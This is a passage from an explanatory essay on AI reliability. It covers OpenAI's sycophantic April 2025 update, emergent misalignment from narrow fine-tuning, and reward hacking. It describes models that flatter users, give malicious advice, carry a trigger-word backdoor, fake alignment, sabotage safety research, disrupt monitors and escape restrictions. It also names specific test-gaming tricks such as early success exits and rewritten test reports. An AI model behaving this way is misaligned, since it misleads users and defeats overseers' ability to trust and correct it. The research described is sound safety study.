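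Sculley and colleagues trace this to the reason developers use machine learning, which is that they can't express the behaviour they want in ordinary program logic. Dividing a system into modules requires a statement of what each part should do, and these developers don't have one. Two meanings of complexity are therefore connected, because a requirement that is hard to write down leads engineers to build a system whose parts are hard to separate.

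Taken literally, the principle is too strong. OpenAI's updates tend to improve what its engineers aim at, and the version it released in March 2025 was better at maths, science and coding. But engineers can't count on everything else staying the same. Sculley and colleagues suggest training separate models and combining their outputs, which works when a problem divides naturally into parts. They also suggest watching for changes in behaviour, measured separately for different kinds of input. For a chatbot, one kind could be messages in which people describe a bad plan and ask for the chatbot's opinion.

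OpenAI needed to test only the combination of changes it was going to release to the public, and it did test that one. Nobody could test every combination, since ten candidate changes can be combined in 1,024 ways.

### Four checks on the finished model

| Check | What it covered | What it showed | Why it missed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Fixed sets of questions on maths, coding, chat, personality and usefulness | Generally good results | None of them tracked sycophancy |
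| Expert trials | Experienced staff talking with the model | Some said that it "felt" slightly off | Sycophancy was not an explicit item, and some testers worried more about tone and style |
| Safety tests | Mostly malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the launch | Flattering an ordinary user fell largely outside them |
| Trial on users | Ratings, side-by-side choices and usage among a small number of people | Users liked the model | Users' approval could not reveal that the model was seeking approval too eagerly |

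The trial on users was the only check that took place in the real world, so it should have been the strongest. But it counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also added to training. A model trained to earn thumbs-up will usually do well in a test that counts them. Safeguards that can fail from a shared cause should count as one, as with an airliner's pumps. A larger trial would have made the result more precise but no more informative about flattery.

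The safety tests were also limited, because they looked mainly for harm that a malicious user might cause with the model's help. OpenAI also ran tests for false statements and deception, but mostly used them to track progress rather than to block a launch. A person who asks for an opinion on a foolish plan has no malicious intent, and the answer they get breaks no rule about dangerous content.

The remaining check was the expert trials, which staff called "vibe checks". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found that the new version, known internally as HH, was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If this reporting is right, the warning was more specific than it appears in OpenAI's account.

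### Launch and withdrawal

The update had good test results, but a few expert testers had doubts about it. OpenAI launched it because users in the trial had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the programmer and commentator Willison (2025) considered OpenAI's biggest mistake to be putting the test results above the testers' doubts.

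OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong. That night, to reduce the flattery quickly, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI could reverse the update within days because users complained loudly and it had kept the old model. Few industries can undo a mistake that quickly. Boeing took far longer to repair the MAX, and Cruise never got its repaired taxis back into driverless service.

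But the March version that OpenAI restored was flattering too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and that version was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not go back further because it wanted to keep the gains in maths, science and coding. The blatantly flattering version lasted less than a week, but OpenAI kept GPT-4o as the default until August, so a milder version stayed in use for months.

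The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases don't measure the harm from the April update, since many happened in other months, and some people among hundreds of millions of users would have had a crisis anyway. But they suggest that the most dangerous form of the fault may not be the one users complain about, because someone who enjoys or believes an absurd compliment has no reason to report it.

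OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert trials, let volunteers try some models early and announce even subtle updates with their known limitations. Its most important promise was to treat deception, personality problems and similar issues as reasons to stop a launch, even when the only evidence is qualitative and trials on users look good. Facebook's rule was that a fix must not greatly reduce the metric it was correcting. OpenAI's promise instead lets testers' doubts block a launch despite good metrics, though the company didn't say how serious those doubts must be.

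### Are human values too complex to specify?

The update is a useful test of an older argument. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a device that brings about any outcome its user can describe. Someone uses it to try to rescue their elderly mother from a burning building. They can't explain "rescue" to the device, so they tell it to increase her distance from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air.

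If the user forbids explosions, their mother falls out of a window instead. Each new clause rules out one bad path but leaves others, because the user also cares about her health, her state of mind, the neighbours and the dog. Yudkowsky concluded that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." Arbital's *Complexity of value* states the general claim in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest complete description of something. The things people want AI systems to want have no short description, so any simple goal someone proposes is almost certainly wrong. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about incomplete objectives makes part of this argument precise.

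Kaj Sotala once argued that even careful people who tried to give an AI good goals would probably fail. By 2015 he had backed away from this view. His *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* accepts Richard Loosemore's objection that an AI that took "make people happy" to mean drugging everyone would misread ordinary requests just as badly, and its developers would notice long before it became powerful. Sotala also thought that learning algorithms might pick up complicated human concepts fairly easily, as a by-product of learning other things.

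He still defended what he called the Weak Difficulty Thesis, which holds that human values are harder to learn and internalise than most other concepts. An otherwise intelligent system may therefore end up with different values. It could behave well in tests because good behaviour is useful there, or it could extend what it learned to new situations in ways most people would reject.

Language models later provided a concrete example of Loosemore's point. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, observes that GPT-4 usually follows the intention behind an instruction and can tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person. Anyone can get these judgements by asking it. Barnett infers that specifying human values is easier than MIRI had suggested, because developers can use a model's judgement instead of writing a list of values. He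 does not argue that GPT-4 cares about those values.

The two sides disagree on that last point. In a note added in 2024, Yudkowsky wrote that his essay was never about what an AI could understand or predict. He thinks complexity matters because developers have to get all of it into the AI's goals. Critics of Barnett's argument compare asking a model for moral judgements to phoning a sensible stranger. The stranger may give excellent advice, but that doesn't make a machine follow it.

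The April update supports a modest version of Yudkowsky's distinction. What OpenAI wanted was easy to state, and the Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy. The fault was also easy to recognise, and users did so within two days. Training still produced a flattering model because the reward depended on users' thumbs-up ratings as well as the written rule. In Jackson's terms, S was sound on this point, but the machine did not meet it.

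The case is poor evidence for the second premise of the four-step argument, that nobody can specify how the system should behave. Testers can detect flattery without a complete theory of human values. They can ask a model the same question twice, once as someone who favours a plan and once as someone who opposes it, and see whether the answer changes to agree with each. This works even if the testers don't know whether the plan is good.

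A short rule doesn't work for everything the Model Spec has to cover. A grieving person may need comfort more than criticism, and a beginner may give up after a harsh but accurate review. Deciding how much to encourage them requires judging what is good for them, so a short rule for encouragement has the problem Byrnes predicted for specifications of open-ended work.

### Complexity or priority?

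OpenAI had good reasons not to foresee the result. Its changes had looked beneficial separately, and the way people used ChatGPT was shifting. The company wrote that people had come to use it for deeply personal advice, "something we didn't see as much even a year ago". In other words, W had changed while the product was in service. Even researchers who studied users' emotions directly were surprised. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a month-long study with 981 people, partly because they suspected that a humanlike voice would make users more attached. The voice made no difference, and the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst outcomes on average. (This doesn't establish that heavy use harmed them, since lonely people may simply use it more.)

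But OpenAI could have measured the result without foreseeing it. A researcher had identified the risk of sycophantic models in 2021, and Anthropic, a competitor, had built a test for it in 2022. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while", and the company was researching emotional reliance but had not yet made that research part of its launch process. OpenAI launched the update even though its own experts had raised doubts. The rate at which users came back each day or week had become an important measure of success, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and HH did well on it.

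The warning looks clearer in hindsight than it did at the time. Expert testers probably have vague misgivings about many versions that turn out to be harmless, so a company that stopped for every misgiving would release very little. OpenAI has not published how often these false alarms occur.

Even so, OpenAI's priorities explain more of this failure than complexity does. Complexity explains why the combined model behaved unexpectedly, but not why OpenAI had no launch test for a fault named in its own specification, or why the staff best placed to notice the fault could not stop the release. Commercial pressure continued after the rollback. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users. A memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the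 year.

### Has flattery decreased?

How sycophantic a model appears depends on what researchers measure. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists several kinds of test. In an early one, Perez and colleagues measured how often models repeat the answer their user seems to prefer, and found that larger models did so more. Sharma and colleagues tested whether five assistants adopted users' mistakes. SYCON Bench measures how quickly a model gives way under repeated pressure, and ELEPHANT measures how far it validates the image people want to have of themselves. A model could improve on one of these tests and get worse on another.

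OpenAI reports large improvements. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it scored responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test messages, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives these results:

| Model | Sycophancy score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.145 |
| GPT-5, fast model | 0.052 |
| GPT-5, reasoning model | 0.040 |

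In early trials with real users, the fast model gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o among free users and 75% less often among paying users. These trials are better evidence than tests on conversations OpenAI chose. Both still rely on the company's own idea of what sycophancy looks like, and a model trained to lower a score may learn to avoid whatever the scorer detects. The commentary *GPT-5s Are Alive* raises this worry. It accepts that subtler flattery is an improvement on the obnoxious kind for now, but warns that people will find it harder to spot.

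OpenAI has since widened its tests. In October 2025 it released an update made with help from more than 170 mental health experts. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of OpenAI's desired behaviour in sensitive conversations, and introduces a test for emotional reliance. Nina Vasan, whose Stanford laboratory helped compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o, found GPT-5 better at recognising mental health problems but unable to detect harmful patterns that develop over a long conversation.

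Reducing flattery can also go too far. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and OpenAI soon let people choose a friendlier personality. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies.

Independent evidence is less encouraging. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent the same 60 messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including leading models of September 2026. The messages covered 30 decisions, each described once by someone leaning one way and once by someone leaning the other. A model that ignored the user's leaning would give arguments supporting it half the time on average, but every model did so more often. The study found no significant trend since 2024 in the balance of arguments or in separate ratings of flattery and agreement.

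This is compatible with OpenAI's figures, because GPT-4o may have been unusually bad in ordinary conversation, and one company can improve while the industry average stays the same. Conlon and Schwardmann also looked only at first replies to questions about economic decisions, which give a model less opportunity for effusive praise than a poem someone shares. Still, their results suggest that much of the slant remains even though developers have removed the most embarrassing flattery.

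A chatbot's slant toward its user's view may do less damage than most people expect. Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,500 people make decisions such as how to invest or how much to give away, sometimes after talking with a chatbot. About 62% of the ordinary chatbot's arguments supported the person's initial leaning. Yet it brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, apparently because it also gave them facts and objections they had not considered. Of 249 experts, 82% had predicted that it would push them apart. When the researchers told the chatbot to be more sycophantic, 77% of its arguments supported the user and the benefit disappeared. The tasks were brief and impersonal, so we can learn little from them about people who talk to a chatbot for hours a day about a delusion.

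Participants also found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable, which seems at odds with the trial in which OpenAI's users preferred HH. But the participants had a decision to make and rated the chatbot straight afterwards, while OpenAI's users talked about whatever they liked and the company measured, among other things, how often they came back.

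## Fine-tuning experiments in which a narrow change spreads

OpenAI changed several things at once in its April 2025 update, so it could only guess how they had combined. Researchers can study the problem more cleanly by making one small change to a model and then testing the rest of its behaviour. They usually do this by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. If neural networks were modular, fine-tuning a model to write worse code would affect only its code.

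### Insecure code

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a model on one narrow task can make it behave badly well outside that task. They first reported the result in February 2025 and later published a fuller version in *Nature*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole and didn't mention it. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the answer also lets anyone on the computer alter the copy.

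The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new requests. It also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. It suggested that a user who was fed up with their husband hire a hitman, and it told another who asked for its thoughts about AI that AIs should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. Across eight such questions, 20% of the model's answers were malicious, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The newer GPT-4.1 reached about 50%, while weaker models showed almost no effect.

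A copy of GPT-4o graded the answers for harm, and the researchers discarded incoherent ones. They had selected the questions, so 20% is not the rate that ordinary users would meet. They also warn that their tests may not predict how much harm such a model could do in practice. But the comparison with the original model is sound, and three control experiments rule out the simplest explanations:

| Fine-tuning data | Explanation it tests | Result |
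|---|---|---|
| Secure code for similar requests | Any fine-tuning on code has this effect | No similar misalignment |
| The same insecure code, but the user asks for it, for example to teach a class | Insecure code has this effect by itself | No similar misalignment |
| Answers that comply with harmful requests | The model has merely lost its habit of refusing | It complied with harmful requests but showed no broad misalignment |

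The teaching example is the most informative because the code is the same and only the user's request differs. It is wrong for a programmer to hide a security hole from a customer, but not to supply one as an example for a class. Betley and colleagues infer that the spread depends on the apparent intention behind the training examples as well as their content.

The effect does not require harmful training data. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) produced it by fine-tuning a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. Screening that data for dangerous content would not have removed any of it.

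Tests can also miss the resulting misalignment. Some of Betley and colleagues' models gave acceptable answers to ordinary questions but misaligned ones when asked to answer in Python code, a format that resembled their training data. The researchers also trained a model to misbehave only when a particular word appeared in the user's message. A tester who didn't know the word would have had little chance of finding the fault.

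### Learning to cheat

Few developers would deliberately train a model to write insecure code, but many accidentally reward models for cheating, because a program that fools an automatic test gets the same score as one that solves the problem. In November 2025, Anthropic and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, published a study of what else a model learns when it is rewarded for cheating.

The researchers taught a model about ways to cheat, using hints in its instructions or invented documents. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks that Anthropic used for its real models. One cheat made the program exit with a success code before any test ran. Another created an object that always counted as equal to whatever the test compared it with, and a third rewrote the test report to show "passed".

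The model learned to cheat, and at the same point in training it began to misbehave in other ways. CyberScoop's *New research finds that Claude breaks bad* lists the misbehavior the researchers measured: pretending to be aligned, sabotaging safety research, disrupting a monitoring system, cooperating with hackers, framing colleagues and reasoning about harmful goals. When they asked the model to work on the software for their own study, it deliberately wrote a weak tool for detecting misalignment. However, it declined a chance to escape its restrictions by building a back door for hackers, though its written reasoning focused on the risk of being caught.

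Anthropic tried the standard remedy, training the model on human feedback about its conversations, but this made the problem harder to see. The model then behaved well in conversation but stayed misaligned in programming work, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. Deleting examples of cheating from the training data did not help, as Mowshowitz notes in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*. Safety training on a wider variety of tasks helped, as did removing opportunities to cheat. When cheating worked only half the time, the effect was about half as large.

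Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four models that anyone can download, and reported the results in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The models had 7 to 120 billion parameters (the network's adjustable numbers). They usually learned to cheat, but the misalignment that followed varied between tests and models. In one test, an AI trading assistant stands to gain influence if a human colleague gets into trouble with regulators. One of the worst models framed the colleague in 65% of trials, but in other tests it disrupted a monitoring system in only 4% of trials and gave bad answers to 2.5% of Betley's questions. The largest model hardly changed when the researchers trained it with hints about cheating. The researchers also found that some of the original graders had counted confused or evasive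 answers as misaligned, so they replaced those graders with a stricter one.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a clearer effect. They trained Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so that cheating was the only way to pass. The model's misalignment score rose as it learned to cheat, and did not rise in runs where it never learned to. The experiments in this section show that the effects of narrow training do spread, but how much they spread varies a lot between models and tests.

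### What a shared feature does to modular design

The leading explanation is that different kinds of bad behaviour depend partly on the same internal features. A feature is a pattern of activity in the network that corresponds to something recognisable, such as sarcasm or a programming language.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how a shared tendency could cause the spread. Suppose a model's likelihood of writing insecure code depends on a score *p* + *a*, where *p* is a general tendency to harm the user and *a* affects only code. Its likelihood of giving malicious advice depends on a score *p* + *b*, where *b* affects only advice. Adding 1 to either score multiplies the odds of that behavior by *e*, or about 2.7.

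Training that raises the code score by 4 might do so by raising *p* and *a* by 2 each. A 10% chance of insecure code would then become 86%. The odds of malicious advice would also rise, by a factor of *e*² or about 7.4, even though the training data contained no advice. If the chance of malicious advice started at 0.1%, it would rise to 0.7%, and a tester who asked 100 questions would have a 48% chance of seeing no malicious advice.

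If the network were modular, there would be no shared *p*. Developers could change *a*, test the code and keep the rest of the safety evidence. With a shared *p*, any change to one behaviour could invalidate the tests of all the others. Aircraft engineers avoid this by partitioning, but developers of a neural network don't choose its partitions, because training determines what the behaviours share. The changes in the ChatGPT update failed only when combined, whereas in these experiments a single change was enough to cause a failure.

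### Finding the shared features

Sharing also has an advantage for safety engineers. If one feature drives many kinds of misbehaviour, they may need to watch only that feature. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for it at OpenAI in four steps:

1. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, to get a list of 2.1 million features in GPT-4o.
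2. They compared the model before and after harmful fine-tuning, and picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most.
3. They artificially raised each of these in the original model and lowered it in the misaligned ones, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misbehaviour.
4. They read the texts that activated those ten, to learn what each one represents.

The strongest of these features, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Raising its activation made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and lowering it made the misaligned models behave better. Several of the other features respond to sarcasm and satire. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, and that harmful fine-tuning strengthens the nasty ones because they are more likely to write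 the bad answers in the fine-tuning data. The model would then also pick up those characters' other habits.

The toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones. It also became more active before the standard misalignment test detected a problem. When 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, the feature was already more active, although the models still scored 0% on the test. The test detected a problem only once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on real coding problems. That model scored 0% on the same test but was more deceptive on other tests.

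The effect was also easy to reverse. After further fine-tuning on 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1% of the misaligned model's answers were misaligned. The same number of examples of good health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%, but that model remained more likely to write insecure code, so the health advice had not fully undone the original change.

Anthropic's persona vectors do a similar job without a list of millions of features. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains the method. From a written description of a trait, such as dishonesty, software gets a model to produce some answers that display the trait and some that don't. The persona vector is the difference between the network's average internal activity in the two cases:

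*v* = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

Developers can then monitor how far a model's activity lies along *v*. They can also add a multiple of *v* to the activity while the model runs, and a negative multiple suppresses the trait. Betley and colleagues report that persona vectors can change the amount of emergent misalignment during and after training.

Later work supports the idea that these features cause the spread. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening single features made aligned models misbehave in up to 62% of answers, and adjusting features in misaligned models brought misbehaviour nearly back to normal. Among a million web documents, they traced the features to stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits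 a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes extracting the relevant directions before any harmful fine-tuning, which is good evidence that the fine-tuning used them rather than created them. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to partly predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards.

### Permission to cheat

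The teaching example suggested an easier remedy than adjusting features. If the spread depends on what a bad answer seems to reveal about the model, developers might prevent the spread by giving the bad answer an innocent explanation during training.

In their simplest demonstration of what they call inoculation prompting, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model learns both habits. But when every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned only to use capitals, and it answered in English once the instruction was removed. The instruction already accounted for the Spanish in the training answers, so training did little to make Spanish a permanent habit.

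The researchers then put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" at the start of each training example of insecure code. When tested without that instruction, the trained model still wrote insecure code but gave far fewer malicious answers to other questions. The same sentence also reduced malicious answers from models trained on examples of cheating or unpopular tastes. An instruction that mentioned writing code but not the errors in it had no such effect, so the meaning of the instruction matters. In the calculation above, the instruction raises *p* temporarily, which weakens the training pressure to raise it permanently.

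Anthropic tested the idea on its cheating model by varying the instructions during training. When the instructions allowed cheating, the model still cheated, but its other misbehaviour fell almost to its previous level. Instructions that strictly forbade cheating produced the most misbehaviour, presumably because a model that cheats under such instructions is also being trained to disobey. The Decoder reports that Anthropic already uses permissive instructions when it trains Claude, as a backstop in case some cheating goes unnoticed.

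Jose and Stastny confirmed that giving models permission to cheat limits the spread of misbehaviour. With that permission, their cheating models scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues got a less clear result with a 7-billion-parameter model, where permissive instructions were associated with some of the highest rates of misbehaviour. One of their training settings seemed to weaken the spread, so there may have been little for the instructions to prevent.

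Developers can also choose good instructions before training by measuring how reliably each candidate brings out the unwanted behaviour in the original model. Another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that the candidates that do this most reliably usually work best. The technique also reduced sycophancy, the fault in the ChatGPT update.

Critics doubt that inoculation will achieve much. Mowshowitz quotes an exchange in which Vie, who tests OpenAI's models by attacking them, took Anthropic's result as strong evidence that alignment is solvable, since developers can break the link between cheating and malice. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thought the result showed that misalignment is hard to avoid. He objected that permission to cheat doesn't stop the cheating, and that developers can't tell a model it may cheat on a task that really matters. Vie replied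 that people should be able to verify the results of such tasks in other ways. Habryka's objection is stronger where nobody can verify them, but it concerns the cheating itself, and inoculation was meant to keep cheating from leading to malice.

### Understanding, or a repair for one fault?

Aircraft engineers understand parts well enough to predict what a change will do before they make it. By that standard, the research on personas has made some progress beyond patching. Researchers can identify a cause, strengthen or weaken it, and detect it before ordinary tests show a problem. They also worked out a remedy from the control experiment with the teaching example, which was not designed to produce one.

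But most of this work began with a fault that someone had already found. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their task was relatively easy because they knew what misbehaviour to look for, a grader could readily detect it, and the fine-tuning was brief. The four most important features were still among the top 100 when they ranked features by activity on the fine-tuning data, without using the misalignment test. That would give an auditor a short list to examine, but they don't know how well the auditor could work out which features cause harm without already knowing what harm to test for.

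Engineers can list the few ways an airliner's windshear warning system can fail, however complex its software. Wang and colleagues have listed ten features that control one kind of failure, emergent misalignment, but they can't say that the other two million or so features are harmless. Even within emergent misalignment, no model's pattern of misbehaviour matched any single feature.

Jose and Stastny's main experiment better shows how far such effects can be predicted. They tried to inoculate a model before it learned to cheat, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as a helpful way to find weaknesses in tests. The model seemed to adopt this view. It spoke well of cheating, defended it in debate and approved of its own cheating answers. An engineer who thought the spread depended on how the model regarded cheating would have expected the documents to work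 as well as an instruction.

The documents made misalignment worse. After the models learned to cheat, the four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, while the five without scored between 0.25 and 0.36. If the documents made no difference, all four would score higher than all five by chance only once in 126 times. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an existing link between cheating and misbehaviour instead of replacing it. In a separate test, documents that created a new link, between cheating and certain ethical opinions, worked as intended. So the same method can work or backfire depending on what the model has already learned, and questioning the model did not reveal which would happen.

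The fault can take a different form in a larger model. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the same class as Anthropic's Opus on 80 tasks that they knew it could cheat on. In simulations, it broke out of its restricted environment, stole passwords and attacked outside companies' computers to get an answer key. The original model never did this. Yet the trained model seemed well behaved whenever there was no grader to satisfy, and Qi and colleagues found no sign of the research sabotage seen in the 2025 study. Its written reasoning showed a strong desire for a high score more than cartoonish malice. They conclude that ordinary behavioural tests would hardly have revealed the problem.

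Researchers can now repair one family of faults well and partly explain why the repair works. Both the repair and the explanation are valuable, especially as reinforcement learning gives models more opportunities to cheat. But aircraft engineers understand aircraft well enough to have reason to believe that no other serious fault is present, and the research on personas doesn't yet give AI researchers reason to believe this about their models.

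### Building networks with separate parts

Some researchers train a network to have parts from the start, instead of looking for parts in a finished one. Gradient routing (2024) does this by controlling which weights each piece of training text can change. The first experiments used models of up to 0.7 billion parameters. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) develops it into a method called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules).

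GRAM adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the network. Training on virology text always changes the virology module, but changes the main network only part of the time. During training on general text, the method sometimes switches on a module at random, so that the main network learns to work with or without it. To remove virology from the finished model, the developer switches off the virology module. Because each module can be on or off, one model with four modules can provide 16 combinations of knowledge.

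Roland and colleagues measure GRAM's performance by how much training an ordinary model would need to do equally well. In a test on children's stories, where each module held one topic, GRAM matched an ordinary model that had completed 94% of its training on general stories. Separate models trained without the removed topics reached 96%, but training five of them takes about five times as much computing. In one example, switching off a topic's module lowered GRAM's figure for that topic to about 61%. Stories share a lot of language, so even a model that was never trained on a topic can predict much of its text.

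They also trained a model with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. It was nearly as good at general text as an ordinary model. They tried to restore a missing subject by fine-tuning the model on about half a million tokens (words or pieces of words), and this was about as hard as teaching the subject to a model that had never seen it. They expect that an attacker with much more data would partly succeed. The approach worked up to 5 billion parameters, the largest size they tried, and the separation was clearer in larger models.

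OpenAI's approach is to make the whole network sparse. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to zero (all but about one in a thousand in the sparsest models). Each unit then connects to only a few others, which makes it easier to trace how the model performs a task. For 20 simple tasks, the parts of the network that performed them were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model of equal ability.

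One task is to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Gao and colleagues found a circuit of 12 units and 9 connections that does this almost perfectly. The model could still do the task when they disabled everything else, but it did badly when they disabled only the circuit. However, the circuit's four main components had 41 connections to the rest of the network, so even this circuit wasn't fully separate from it.

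Another circuit was understood well enough to predict when the model would fail, which is the kind of understanding engineers want. The circuit determines how many brackets are needed to close a list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. In a simplified version, two opening brackets among 10 symbols give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But two brackets among 20 symbols also average 0.1, so the circuit will count them as one. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted from the circuit that long lists would cause errors. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability.

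Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day to explain. Sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and the researchers think these models are unlikely ever to match leading ones. The team had not managed to scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. It has also begun training sparse models to imitate ordinary ones, so that people can study the readable copies, but those results are preliminary. A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that for a substantial share of a sparse model's nonzero weights, researchers could state and check what each one meant, which was not true of ordinary models.

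Neither approach yet separates the behaviors that become linked in emergent misalignment. GRAM needs someone to label the training text, which is fairly easy for virology because the papers come from known sources. A tendency to deceive is harder to label because it can show up in code, medical advice or fiction, and labelers would not have flagged the tastes in recorder music that made a model misbehave. Even for subjects like virology, Anthropic points out that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

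## Long tasks and teams of AI agents: does splitting the work help?

Even when developers can't divide a neural network into separate parts, they can break a long task into steps, check each step, and give different steps to different agents. An agent is a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions. A team of agents with narrow jobs looks a lot like modular design, even if the inner workings of each agent are opaque.

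Long tasks need checks because the chance of a mistake grows with each step. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right and can't recover from a mistake will complete a 100-step task with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. To complete 99% of such tasks, it could make only about one mistake in 10,000 steps. But if a check after each step catches nine in ten mistakes and the agent retries those steps, an agent that gets 99% of steps right will complete the task about 90% of the time.

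*Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) argues that reliability does fall exponentially as reasoning gets longer, even when a model knows enough to solve the problem. But the simple arithmetic also assumes that mistakes are independent, and *Beyond pass@1* (2026) points out that a confused agent tends to stay confused. Suppose an agent errs on 0.1% of steps in nine runs out of ten and on 9.1% of steps in the tenth. It still gets 99% of its steps right on average but now completes 81% of the 100-step tasks, because most of its mistakes fall in the same few runs.

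The limit also rises as models improve. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that the length of tasks AI systems complete half the time, measured by how long a person would need, has doubled about every seven months since 2019.

### Consistent mistakes and random ones

One way to catch mistakes is to have a model do the same work several times and compare the results. This works only if the model doesn't make the same mistake every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent models' mistakes are, in research for a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They split a model's error into two parts:

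error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result over many attempts at a task is from the right one. Variance is how much the attempts differ from one another. Suppose two models each fail 60% of the time, and a success scores 1 and a failure 0:

| Model | Bias² | Variance | Variance as a share of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the same 60% of tasks every time | 0.60 | 0 | 0% |
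| Has a 60% chance of failing at each attempt | 0.36 | 0.24 | 40% |

The model that fails at random averages 0.4 on every task. That is 0.6 short of perfect, and the square of that shortfall is 0.36. The variance of its scores is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The consistent model always scores 0 on the tasks it fails, so its scores don't vary between attempts.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models in several sizes. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as whether a model would accept changes to its training objectives. Each model attempted each task about 30 times.

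In every setting, variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned longer or took more actions. Models usually reason longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their mistakes were less consistent.

The effect of a model's size depended on the difficulty of the task. On easy general-knowledge questions, the mistakes of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent. On the hardest questions, variance's share of the error stayed level or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, so their ability to aim for the right point improved faster than their ability to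 reach it reliably.

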